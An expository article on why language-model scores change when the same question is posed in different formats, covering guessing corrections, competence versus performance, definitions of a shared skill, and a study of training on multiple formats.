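# Measuring generalisation to unseen task formats in AI evaluation

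## What a change of task format is, and why failure is hard to read

Generalisation to unseen task formats is an AI model's ability to apply a skill to tasks posed in a form that its training did not prepare it for. Most published scores for large language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers and a fixed way of marking them. People who read such a score usually want to learn something broader, such as whether the model knows chemistry. The score supports that broader claim only if the model can still use the skill when the task is posed differently. Evaluators therefore vary the format and compare the scores. A drop in score is hard to interpret because a missing skill is only one of several possible causes.

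Take the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. An evaluator can test it in at least four ways:

- as a sentence to complete: "The capital of Australia is ..."
- as a multiple-choice question with the options Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth
- as a statement to judge true or false: "Sydney is the capital of Australia"
- as an open question: "Which city is the capital of Australia?"

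We would expect a person who knows the fact to pass all four, but language models are less consistent. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks into these four forms, with three wordings of each. It counted a question as solved when the model got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, a fairly small language model, solved 62.6% of the true/false versions, 47.7% of the multiple-choice versions, 26.6% of the open versions and 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank versions.

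### What makes up a format

A task's format has three parts: how the evaluator presents the problem, what kind of response the model has to give, and how the evaluator scores that response. Suppose the task is to name the capital of Australia. Listing four cities to choose from changes the presentation. Requiring a single letter changes the response. Accepting only the exact string "Canberra", or taking off marks for a wrong guess, changes the scoring. A format effect is a difference in score caused by changing the format while keeping the task's content the same.

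Changes to the required response or the scoring are easy to overlook because the question can stay the same. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) treats the two together as a "scoring scheme", a notion from educational testing, and tries six alternatives to plain accuracy on 31 language models. In one scheme, the model lists the options it believes are wrong. In another, it keeps answering until it picks the right option, and its score falls with each extra attempt. Both schemes changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the instructions did, whereas a scheme that let models abstain and penalised wrong answers changed the ranking little. The paper takes the shifts as a sign that the schemes measure different abilities, but someone who only wanted to measure the models' knowledge of science could call the same shifts format effects. The choice between these descriptions depends on how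 one defines the skill, which is a separate problem.

The term "unseen" is also hard to apply. Strictly, an unseen format is absent from a model's training data or rare in it. Developers of the leading models do not publish that data, so outsiders can seldom check. Researchers who do the training themselves can make a narrower claim. Liu and colleagues tuned a model only on multiple-choice questions, so the other three formats were unseen in the tuning, though the model's earlier training text almost certainly included true/false statements. With a commercial model, an evaluator can invent a format after the model's release, or argue that a format is too odd to be common in the training data.

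A model may also have seen the test questions themselves during training, not just their format. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. If a model does well on questions it has seen and badly on rewritten ones, the gap may be due to memorised answers as well as task familiarity, meaning how far training has prepared the model for the form of the test.

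### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". English grammar allows the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" and gives it a definite meaning, but most listeners can't follow it. Chomsky attributes such failures to limits of memory and similar factors, not to a fault in the listener's grammar. A linguist observes only performance and has to infer competence from it, just as an evaluator has to infer a model's ability from its scores.

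Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers, and borrowed a method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but poor control of their hands could explain this equally well. Psychologists therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Similarly, chimpanzees might fail to speak because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he still did not acquire its grammar. In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested again. A failure that disappears was probably a matter of performance,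 while one that persists makes a lack of competence more likely, though a better test might still change that conclusion.

Some of Firestone's machine cases depend on the response format. Image classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "school bus". This is less strange than it looks, because the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "noise". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same images and a similarly restricted choice, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. The response format cannot explain some other failures. Nine image-recognition networks of the late 2010s stayed at or near chance on problems that required judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing measurable from a million.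 People and networks had the same two answers available.

It is disputed whether the distinction between competence and performance fits language models, since Chomsky framed competence as knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids that word by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success "under ideal conditions", and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) is more doubtful. Human lapses often have temporary causes that an experimenter can control, and a badly chosen prompt is not quite equivalent to these. Millière sees a closer parallel inside the network, where two learned procedures may compete to determine the output.

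The looser definition seems good enough for work on formats, but it depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions". If evaluators can keep changing the conditions until the model succeeds, no failure will ever be evidence against competence. They need an independent reason to think that a given condition is an obstacle and not part of the skill.

### Four explanations for a failure

Suppose a model picks Canberra from the four options and then fails the open question, and suppose this happens across hundreds of facts. At least four explanations fit:

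- The model lacks the skill, and something else produced its success in the familiar format.
- The model has the skill but does not grasp what the new task requires.
- The new version is harder, or needs an additional skill.
- The model answered correctly and the scorer marked the answer wrong.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who fails a test about another person's false belief because she does not understand the wording of the question. They describe a parallel in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model may be unable to answer in the format the test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct continuation of the story than to an incorrect one.

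Millière and Rathkopf discuss a similar result for grammar, from Hu and Frank. In one test, a model saw "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and had to give the number of the better sentence. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences often produced better results. Judging sentences is an additional task beyond tracking grammar, and some models were bad at it. Millière and Rathkopf also report a case in which people had outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

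Extra difficulty is harder to rule out, because a change of format nearly always changes what the solver has to do. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about Scrum, a method for organising software teams. The models averaged about 94% on questions with one correct option, 88% on questions with several and 87.5% on true/false statements. The paper plausibly explains that a question with several correct options requires the complete set, and that one restrictive word can change the answer to a true/false statement. But each format had its own 32 questions, so the true/false statements may also have covered harder material, and the design cannot separate that from the effect of format.

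Sometimes researchers disagree about whether the added demand is part of the skill being tested. Language models do much worse on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) when the experimenter shuffles the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, and that the models they tested counted badly without tools. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) draw a broader distinction between knowing a language's rules and having the reasoning or world knowledge needed to use it. A wrong answer to a problem posed in words could come from a gap in either.

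Formats also differ in how much working they allow. A model that must answer with a single letter has less computation available than one that can write out its steps. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can solve a problem it previously failed when it is allowed more working.

The scorer makes errors mostly on free answers. A program that compares strings will reject "It's Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" if the key contains only "Canberra". Liu and colleagues considered string matching too brittle and had three other language models vote on each free answer. On a sample of 200 responses, their automatic scoring agreed with the majority of human markers 95% of the time. That is good, but an error rate of a few per cent is about as large as the gaps between formats in the Scrum study. The errors matter most if they fall mainly on one format.

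### When the earlier success was not real

The opposite mistake is to trust the score in the familiar format. A multiple-choice question contains its own answer, and people who write the wrong options leave clues that a model can pick up. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber warn that such shortcuts let models find the right option without knowing the answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that checks for this. It gives a model the options without the question, and has it choose an answer and guess the question. A second prompt then compares the guessed question with the real one. A model that rebuilds the question from the options and answers it has arguably used knowledge, whereas one that picks the right option but guesses the wrong question has probably followed some cue.

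Pure guessing is easier to detect. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating each question. A model that guesses at random among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times in a row. But repetition does little to detect a shortcut unless the evaluator also alters the options, because a model that always picks the longest option will pick it every time.

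### The correction for guessing

Most evaluations do not repeat questions, and there an old formula from educational testing gives a first estimate. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *n* options on all the others. Its expected score *s* is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and so *k* = (*s* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*).

Say a model scores 80% on four-option questions and 50% on open versions of the same questions. The formula gives *k*, the share of answers the model knew, as (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 73%. The model guessed on the remaining 27% and was right on a quarter of those, so guessing explains about 7 of the 30 points in the gap. The other 23 points need a different explanation. With true/false statements, a score of 80% would mean the model knew only 60% of the answers, and with ten options, 78%.

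Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the version that schools used, which divides the number of wrong answers by *n* − 1 and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. On 100 questions that is 80 − 20/3, again about 73. Recent benchmarks use the same arithmetic. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it to each question separately because the number of options varies. *FactoryBench* (2026), on industrial machines, corrects each format before averaging across them, since a score of 0.5 is no better than chance when guessing yields 0.5 but well above it when guessing yields 0.25. In item response theory, a family of statistical models of test-taking, 1/*n* is the minimum probability of a correct answer, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes that minimum in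 its predictions of benchmark scores.

Correcting for random guessing lowers GLM4-9B's score on true/false statements from 62.6% to 25%, which falls between its scores on the sentences with a blank and on the open questions. The large apparent advantage of the true/false format was no more than random guessing would produce, but similar scores do not show that the model solved the same questions in each format.

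The weak point is the assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". Test-takers can rule out wrong options. If the model in the example could discard one wrong option whenever it did not know the answer, it would guess right a third of the time, the estimated share of answers it knew would fall to 70%, and guessing would account for 10 points of the gap. If it could discard two, the figures would be 60% and 20 points. The assumption can also cause an error in the other direction, because a model with a false belief picks a wrong option and does worse than chance.

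Frary adds that people recognise answers they cannot produce. Someone may pick the correct spelling of a word from a list and still misspell it in dictation, and no theory predicts the size of that difference, so it has to be measured by experiment. A corrected multiple-choice score therefore does not estimate the score on open questions. The 23 points left over in the example may include recognition without recall, partial knowledge, misread instructions and marking errors in unknown proportions, so they do not measure a missing skill.

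### The comparison behind each research design

Researchers have several ways of separating these explanations, and each relies on a different comparison.

- Studies with matched items compare one model's scores on versions of the same question that differ only in format.
- Studies of altered problems compare a familiar task with a counterfactual task, which changes one rule, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. Many add a comprehension check, a control question to test whether the model has understood the new rule.
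- Held-out suites compare scores on the benchmarks that developers used while building a model with scores on benchmarks that they kept back for the finished model.
- Correlational studies compare many models at once, to see whether those that do well on one test of a skill also do well on another, and how much of the agreement comes from a shared format.
- Controlled training compares copies of a model that differ in the formats they trained on, and internal analysis compares what happens inside a network when the same problem arrives in two forms.
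- Train-before-test compares models after all of them have had the same practice on the task.

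## How the shared skill is defined

All of these designs compare tasks on the assumption that they need the same skill. This is a latent skill, one that evaluators infer from scores on several tasks. Before they can call a drop in score a failure to transfer, they have to say why the tasks belong together. There are five common reasons:

- An expert puts both tasks under one heading, such as "mathematical reasoning".
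- One task is a rewording of the other.
- The same rule or procedure solves both.
- Across many models, scores on the two tasks rise and fall together.
- Raters judge that both tasks make the same demands on the solver.

These definitions can classify the same pair of problems differently. "What is 23 + 34?" and a story about a farmer who has 23 sheep and buys 34 more need the same addition, so they match by procedure. But the story is more than a rewording of the question, and it requires more reading. A model that adds well but reads badly will do worse on the story. Whether that counts as a failure to transfer depends on why the evaluator paired the two problems.

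### What each reason leaves open

Evaluators usually group tasks under headings chosen by an expert. The developers of the open language model Tülu 3, for instance, worked from a list of core skills. But one heading can cover very different tasks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmarks that are all meant to test reasoning. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on them. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions that needed less reasoning but more scientific knowledge than the benchmark on which it scored 61.8%. An evaluator who relied on the heading might have concluded that the model's reasoning did not transfer to GPQA.

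*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of structurally similar questions, rather than by benchmark name. This guards against reading too much into one failed question, which may only have been ambiguous. But someone still has to choose which similarities matter. If questions must share a format to count as similar, a gap between formats shows two capabilities at different levels; otherwise it shows one unstable capability.

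Rewording seems the safest reason to treat two tasks as testing the same skill. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under minor changes of wording. But it isn't always clear which changes are minor. Replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34" surely is. Removing the options from a multiple-choice question is harder to classify, because the question and the correct answer stay the same but the solver has to do something different.

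A shared procedure is a reason to treat two tasks as testing the same skill, however they are worded. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) describes a task by the properties that determine its correct answer. To choose between "is" and "are" in "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", a speaker needs the grammatical number of the subject and can ignore the inserted phrase. To name the category that orangutans belong to, the speaker can also ignore grammatical number. Davies and colleagues alter a model's internal representation of one property at a time and check whether its answer changes only when that property matters. They define competence as the average agreement, from 0 to 1, between the model's answers and those that the structure of the task implies. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models, on 14 tasks about relations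 between words.

The evaluator still has to decide what the structure of the task is, and different solvers may reach the same answer in different ways. One person adds 23 and 34 column by column, while another adds 30 to 23 and then adds 4. A model might use one method for multiple-choice questions and another for open ones. The two tasks would then share a rule under the evaluator's definition, but the model would not apply that rule to both.

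Defining a shared skill by correlated scores requires no theory of the task, but the result depends on which models the researcher includes. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes behind many scores, has given different factors for language models within months as researchers added new models to the sample. Correlations can also mislead because a larger model may beat a smaller one at two unrelated tasks.

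### The skill graph

Most tasks need several skills at once, which none of these definitions handles explicitly. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) represents this with a graph that connects short pieces of text to the skills needed to understand them. Each text has multiple-choice questions that test whether the model has understood it. One example is the text "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", with a question about who feared violence. Answering it takes grammar and some knowledge of councilmen and demonstrations.

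A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the questions about a text drawn at random from the texts joined to that skill. For example, suppose resolving pronouns is joined to texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and arithmetic only to texts 3 and 4. Each text has one question, and all count equally. A model that fails only on text 4 has a competence of 75% at pronouns and 50% at arithmetic. Its competence at the pair of skills is also 50%, because only texts 3 and 4 are joined to both. The failure on text 4 lowers all three figures, even if arithmetic was the only problem. In the same way, a format that needs an extra skill lowers the measured competence at every other skill tested through it.

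Arora and Goyal built the graph to explain why language models seem to gain many skills together as they grow. With 10,000 skills, there are over 400 trillion possible groups of four, far more than the training text could illustrate, so a model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it did not see in training.

The theory does not need a list of the skills, which is fine for a proof but doesn't tell an evaluator where one skill ends and another begins. The theory's multiple-choice questions do not appear in the training text, so their format is new to the model. Arora and Goyal assume without proving that the model's errors on these questions closely track its avoidable errors in predicting ordinary text. They also admit that the format suits some skills badly. For instance, a multiple-choice question about irony reveals the irony because one of the options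 explains it.

### Demand scales

Zhou and colleagues replace the yes-or-no lines of a skill graph with numbers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover volume, meaning how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, meaning how unusual the task is. Unguessability, which is measured separately, is how likely a guess is to fail. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

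OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The levels are rougher, since they follow a rule of thumb that each step up makes a correct answer about ten times rarer among people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to improve on this by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

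To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of that scale and keep only those whose other demands are no higher. Failures on these questions are then more likely to be due to the demand being measured. They plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The area under the curve is the model's ability, which usually equals the level where the model has a 50% chance of success.

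In an example from the preprint of the paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Including many copies of the hardest questions would lower that score to below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. This kind of ability also does not depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike the results of a factor analysis.

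The ratings predict success fairly well. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor that takes a question's ratings and gives the probability of a correct answer. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks, and 0.75 for unseen benchmarks. A language model that they tuned to predict success from the question's text did about as well on familiar tasks and scored 0.79 on unseen tasks, but fell much further behind on unseen benchmarks.

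These results are limited evidence about unseen formats, because the tasks were new to the predictor but the language models may have been trained on many like them. The benchmarks also covered a narrow range of formats, with only short-answer open questions and multiple-choice questions with at least four options. The atypicality scale comes close to measuring task familiarity, but it gives each question the same rating for all models, however different their training.

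The scales show a change of format as a change in demands. Removing the answer options from a question raises its unguessability and may also raise the demand on verbal expression. By this definition, two formats test the same skill to the extent that their ratings match.

### Ability as success when the model tries

Even with matching ratings, an evaluator still doesn't know what to conclude when a model succeeds in one format and fails in another. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on philosophical work on human abilities to propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the settings for choosing each word and how software splits text into pieces for the model.

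"Trying" here means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, without implying anything about intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by checking that the output changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant. Suppose a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct. If the evaluator replaces 23 with 24 and the answer is still 57, the model was not adding.

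A full evaluation repeats this over many questions and several sets of conditions. The evaluator discards the answers where the model was not trying and measures the success rate on the rest. If the rate is high under any one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin infer that a fair comparison may give each model the prompt that suits it best, rather than giving them all the same prompt.

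This definition is much easier to meet than the one in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. A model that solves 95% of sums in one template and 10% in each of nine others would average 18.5%, so it would probably lack the capability under a definition that averages over prompts. Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the capability, as long as its successes in the first template were not coincidental.

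The test for trying has a weakness when the question is about format. The evaluator must already have decided that both versions pose the same problem before calling a change of format irrelevant. If a model then answers the two versions differently, it fails the test and the evaluator discards its answers, so the inconsistency does not count against it. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 60 sums out of 100 and gets 57 of those right. It succeeds on 95% of the sums it "tries", although it answered only 57 of the 100 correctly in both formats. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this when they say that the evidence is weaker the more answers the evaluator discards.

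They concede other limits as well. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second half of the test can rarely be applied. It is also unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out memorised answers. No test of behaviour can separate two abilities that always produce the same output, and they suggest that evaluators may have to look inside the model in such cases.

### Which obstacles belong to the skill

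Millière and Rathkopf define competence in terms of "ideal conditions" and ask which conditions an evaluator may fairly change. They describe two mistakes that come from judging language models by human standards. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to treat every failure as a lack of competence. The second, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model has a skill merely because it works differently from a person.

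They count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the skill. Judging which of two sentences is better meets both conditions when the skill is tracking grammar. Whether a demand matters also depends on the solver. Counting makes the letter puzzles harder for language models but has little effect on people who can look back at the alphabet.

Some obstacles are unrelated to the task's format. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where larger jars were needed "because the ... were too big". With few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". They also cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used for hours on a clock. It had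 already formed a general method, but memorised answers still interfered with its performance on new sums.

Chauvinism matters most for definitions that rely on a shared procedure. If "addition" means the method that children learn at school, then a network with a different but equally general method cannot add. Millière and Rathkopf reject that conclusion because they judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. By the same standard, they would deny competence to a network that only looked up memorised sums.

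Millière and Rathkopf argue that human skills are a good place to start looking but should not be a requirement. One objection is that the human standard is the right one, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that if the definition of a skill included its physical basis in the brain, no computer could have it, and experiments would be pointless. Millière adds that the comparison must be fair. Researchers often excuse human errors as lapses but expect near-perfect scores from machines. If human competence is closer to human performance than linguists usually assume, people's errors should count against them too.

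A harder objection is that whether counting is "conceptually independent" of analogy depends on what one means by analogy, which was the original dispute. Experiments can settle only part of this. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task with no help ("natural capability") and again with the correct results of the preliminary steps supplied ("intrinsic capability"). An evaluator could similarly give a model each letter's position in the letter puzzles. If the model then solved them, counting would explain its earlier failure, but someone who thinks that analogy includes keeping track of positions could still say that the model lacks part of the skill.

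### Skill and familiarity in one formula

A simple formula shows why scores alone cannot settle such disputes. It extends a basic model from item response theory:

logit *P* = *θ* − *b* − *f* + *g*

Here *P* is the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which is 0 when *P* is 50%, 1 at about 73% and 2 at about 88%. The model's skill is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, the format's difficulty is *f*, and the model's familiarity with the format is *g*. The formula does not account for guessing.

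If *b* and *f* are zero, and model A gets 88% of multiple-choice questions right while model B gets 73%, then *θ* + *g* is about 2 for A and 1 for B. A may be more skilled, or it may only have had more practice with multiple-choice questions. More questions in the same format would give more precise estimates of the two sums, but wouldn't show how much of each is *θ* and how much is *g*.

If the test also includes open questions of equal difficulty, and A gets 50% on them while B again gets 73%, at least three explanations fit all four scores exactly. In each, B's familiarity is zero for both formats.

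| Explanation | A's skill | B's skill | A's familiarity with multiple choice | A's familiarity with open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has had extra practice with multiple choice | 0 | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| A is unused to open questions | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Both, in equal measure | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

So either model may be more skilled, or they may be equally skilled. Moving from open questions to multiple choice helps A by 2 logits more than it helps B. Skill and format difficulty cancel out of that comparison, so the difference reflects familiarity, but the scores do not show which format is the unusual one for A.

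To get a single answer, the evaluator needs a convention. A natural one is that each model's familiarity averages to zero over the formats in the test. This selects the last row of the table, where the two models have equal skill. But it also makes the choice of formats part of the definition of skill, so changing the formats can change a model's skill even if the model stays the same. Suppose the evaluator adds a fill-in-the-blank format, also of equal difficulty, on which both models score as they did on open questions. A's skill falls to 0.67 while B's stays at 1. If the evaluator instead adds a format on which they score as they did on multiple choice, A's skill rises to 1.33.

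Format difficulty also needs a convention, because a format that is equally strange to every model produces the same scores as one that is hard. And *g* captures anything specific to one model in one format, not only practice. If open questions require recall and A is bad at recall, that will also appear as low familiarity. Only evidence from outside the scores, such as knowledge of what the models trained on, can separate these explanations.

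### Is a skill that fails to transfer the same skill?

A model that adds numerals correctly but fails when the numbers are written as words may never have had the skill of addition, only a narrower skill with numerals. For example, it may have memorised sums in numerals without learning a general method. But it might also apply a sound method of addition and misread the words. The failure alone does not distinguish these cases, so deciding between them requires evidence about how the model produced its answers.

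The claim that a skill transfers to new formats is useless if evaluators can narrow the skill's definition after each failure, because the claim can then never be wrong. An evaluator could cut "addition" down to "addition of numerals", and then to "addition of numerals with a plus sign", until the definition excluded every format the model had failed. Blaming every failure on the format is no better. Both are harder to do if evaluators say before the test which formats the skill should cover and why.

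The definition of a skill should include format-independence when the claim is about use in many formats. If someone says that a model "knows chemistry" and expects people to question it in their own words, the claim covers those wordings too. The definition can be narrower when the use is narrower. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems in which users pick from a fixed menu of questions, so it hardly matters whether the model could handle other wordings. Sometimes following a format is itself the skill, as when a program needs its data in a particular layout.

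In other cases transfer is an empirical finding if the reason for pairing the tasks does not depend on the scores. For example, raters can judge the demands of two tasks, or agree that one rewords the other, before any model attempts them. But if correlation defines the shared skill, two formats whose scores do not rise and fall together across models measure different skills, so there is no shared skill that could have failed to transfer. A single model can still show a failure to transfer if it does well in one format and badly in the other when most models do about equally well in both.

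## Asking the same question in several formats

Asking the same question in several formats is the most direct way to look for a format effect. If a model answers correctly in one format but not in another, the failure probably isn't due to a complete lack of the relevant knowledge, unless the correct answer was a guess.

### Building matched items

Matched items are hard to write because many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Liu and colleagues began with 80,694 questions and had four language models judge whether each one could also work as a true/false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. The models were told to reject questions that offered "none of the above" or asked which option was "most suitable". At least three models approved 30,669 of the questions, which was the threshold for keeping them. Later checks cut the number to 11,842,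 about 15% of the original pool, so the results apply only to questions that can be converted between formats.

One of the four models wrote each new version, two others reviewed it, and the fourth made the decision when the reviewers disagreed. Each question had twelve versions, three per format. To make a true/false statement, the writing model combined the question with one of its answer options, right or wrong. The researchers kept the numbers of true and false statements about equal.

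Three people then checked a sample and judged that, on average, 98% of the versions kept the meaning of the original, 92% kept the answer, and 91% made sense without further context. That is good for automatic rewriting, but the errors add up when a model has to succeed in every format. Suppose one version in ten, at random, is too flawed for any model to answer correctly. Liu and colleagues require only two correct wordings out of three, which compensates for most of these flaws, but about 11% of the questions would still be unsolvable in at least one format.

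### Solved in one format, solved in all four

Two formats could both score 50% with no overlap in the questions solved, so Liu and colleagues also count questions across formats, in two ways:

- **pass@4** is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of the four formats.
- **pass^4** is the share that it solves in all four.

The paper calls the ratio pass^4 / pass@4 "cross-format robustness". It is the probability that a model solves a question in all four formats, given that it solves it in at least one. If a model solves 80 of 100 questions in at least one format and 20 in all four, the ratio is 25%.

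Before any extra training, GLM4-9B had a pass@4 of 76.7% and a pass^4 of 12.1%, a ratio of 15.8%. The ratio makes the model look severely inconsistent, partly because pass^4 can never exceed the score in the hardest format, which was 24.8% for sentences with a blank. If success in one format were unrelated to success in another, pass^4 would be only 2%, the product of the four scores. The actual figure was six times that, so the model tended to succeed on the same questions across formats.

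### What guessing does to the ratio

Guessing raises pass@4 far more than pass^4. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a model that has a chance *p* of guessing each wording correctly solves the question with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For true/false statements, *p* is 1/2 and the result is 0.5. For questions with four options, *p* is 1/4 and the result is about 0.16. A model that only guesses, independently each time, and never gets the fill-in-the-blank or open question right would fail both of the other formats with probability 0.5 × 0.84, or 0.42. It would therefore "solve" about 58% of the questions in at least one format, although its pass^4 would be zero.

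Some of the source benchmarks have ten options per question, which lowers the chance of passing by guesswork to about 0.03 and the pass@4 of a model that only guesses to 51%. If such a model makes the same guess in all three wordings of a four-option question, its pass@4 rises to 62.5%.

The ratio is a poor measure of consistency because it rises with knowledge even when consistency is perfect. A model that knows 12% of the answers, gives them correctly in every format, and guesses on everything else should have a ratio of 100%, since its knowledge doesn't depend on the format. But its pass@4 is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.58, or 63%, so its ratio is 19%, barely above GLM4-9B's 15.8%. If the model knew half of the answers, its ratio would be 63%.

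Liu and colleagues infer that larger models are less sensitive to format, based on the larger GLM4-32B's ratio of 28.9%. But its pass^4 was also higher, at 26%. A model that was perfectly consistent on the questions it knew and guessed on the rest would have seen its ratio rise from 19% to 38% over the same range of pass^4, so the larger model's higher ratio could come from knowing more.

A better denominator is the number of questions a model solves in a format where guesses rarely succeed. Of the questions that GLM4-9B solved in open form, it solved 45% in all four formats. That is higher than 15.8%, but the model is still far from consistent.

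Guessing also does not explain every difference between formats. Correcting for it removed the advantage of true/false statements, but seeing the options in multiple-choice questions still helped. The corrected share of known answers on those questions was between 30% and 46%, depending on the number of options and whether the model repeats its guesses, compared with a score of 26.6% on open questions.

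### Training on several formats

Liu and colleagues then trained copies of GLM4-9B on 9,476 of the questions and tested them on the other 2,366. They trained one copy on every training question in all four formats, and another on a random 30% in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. They trained a control copy only on multiple-choice questions, with as many training examples as the 30% copy. The last column below shows the share of solved open questions that the model solved in every format, calculated from the published scores.

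| Training | pass@4 | pass^4 | Ratio | pass^4 as a share of open questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 45.4% |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 57.3% |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% | 45.5% |

The last two rows give the fair comparison, because those copies had equal amounts of training. Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2% but did not change pass^4. Training on varied formats raised both pass^4 and the score on the stricter measure. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern, with pass^4 rising from 6.7% to 13.4% after training on all four formats, but only to 6.8% after training on multiple choice alone. Since the test questions were not in the training set, the models can hardly have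 gained by memorising their answers.

The rise in pass@4 is less impressive, because most of it may come from better true/false answers. Training on all four formats raised pass@4 by 15.5 points and the true/false score by 14.9. The true/false gain may in turn come partly from the way this pipeline writes its statements. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, the same training raised the true/false score only from 62.1% to 62.3%, and the score on open questions from 23.4% to 24.6%. This is only weak evidence, since those tasks differ in content as well as origin.

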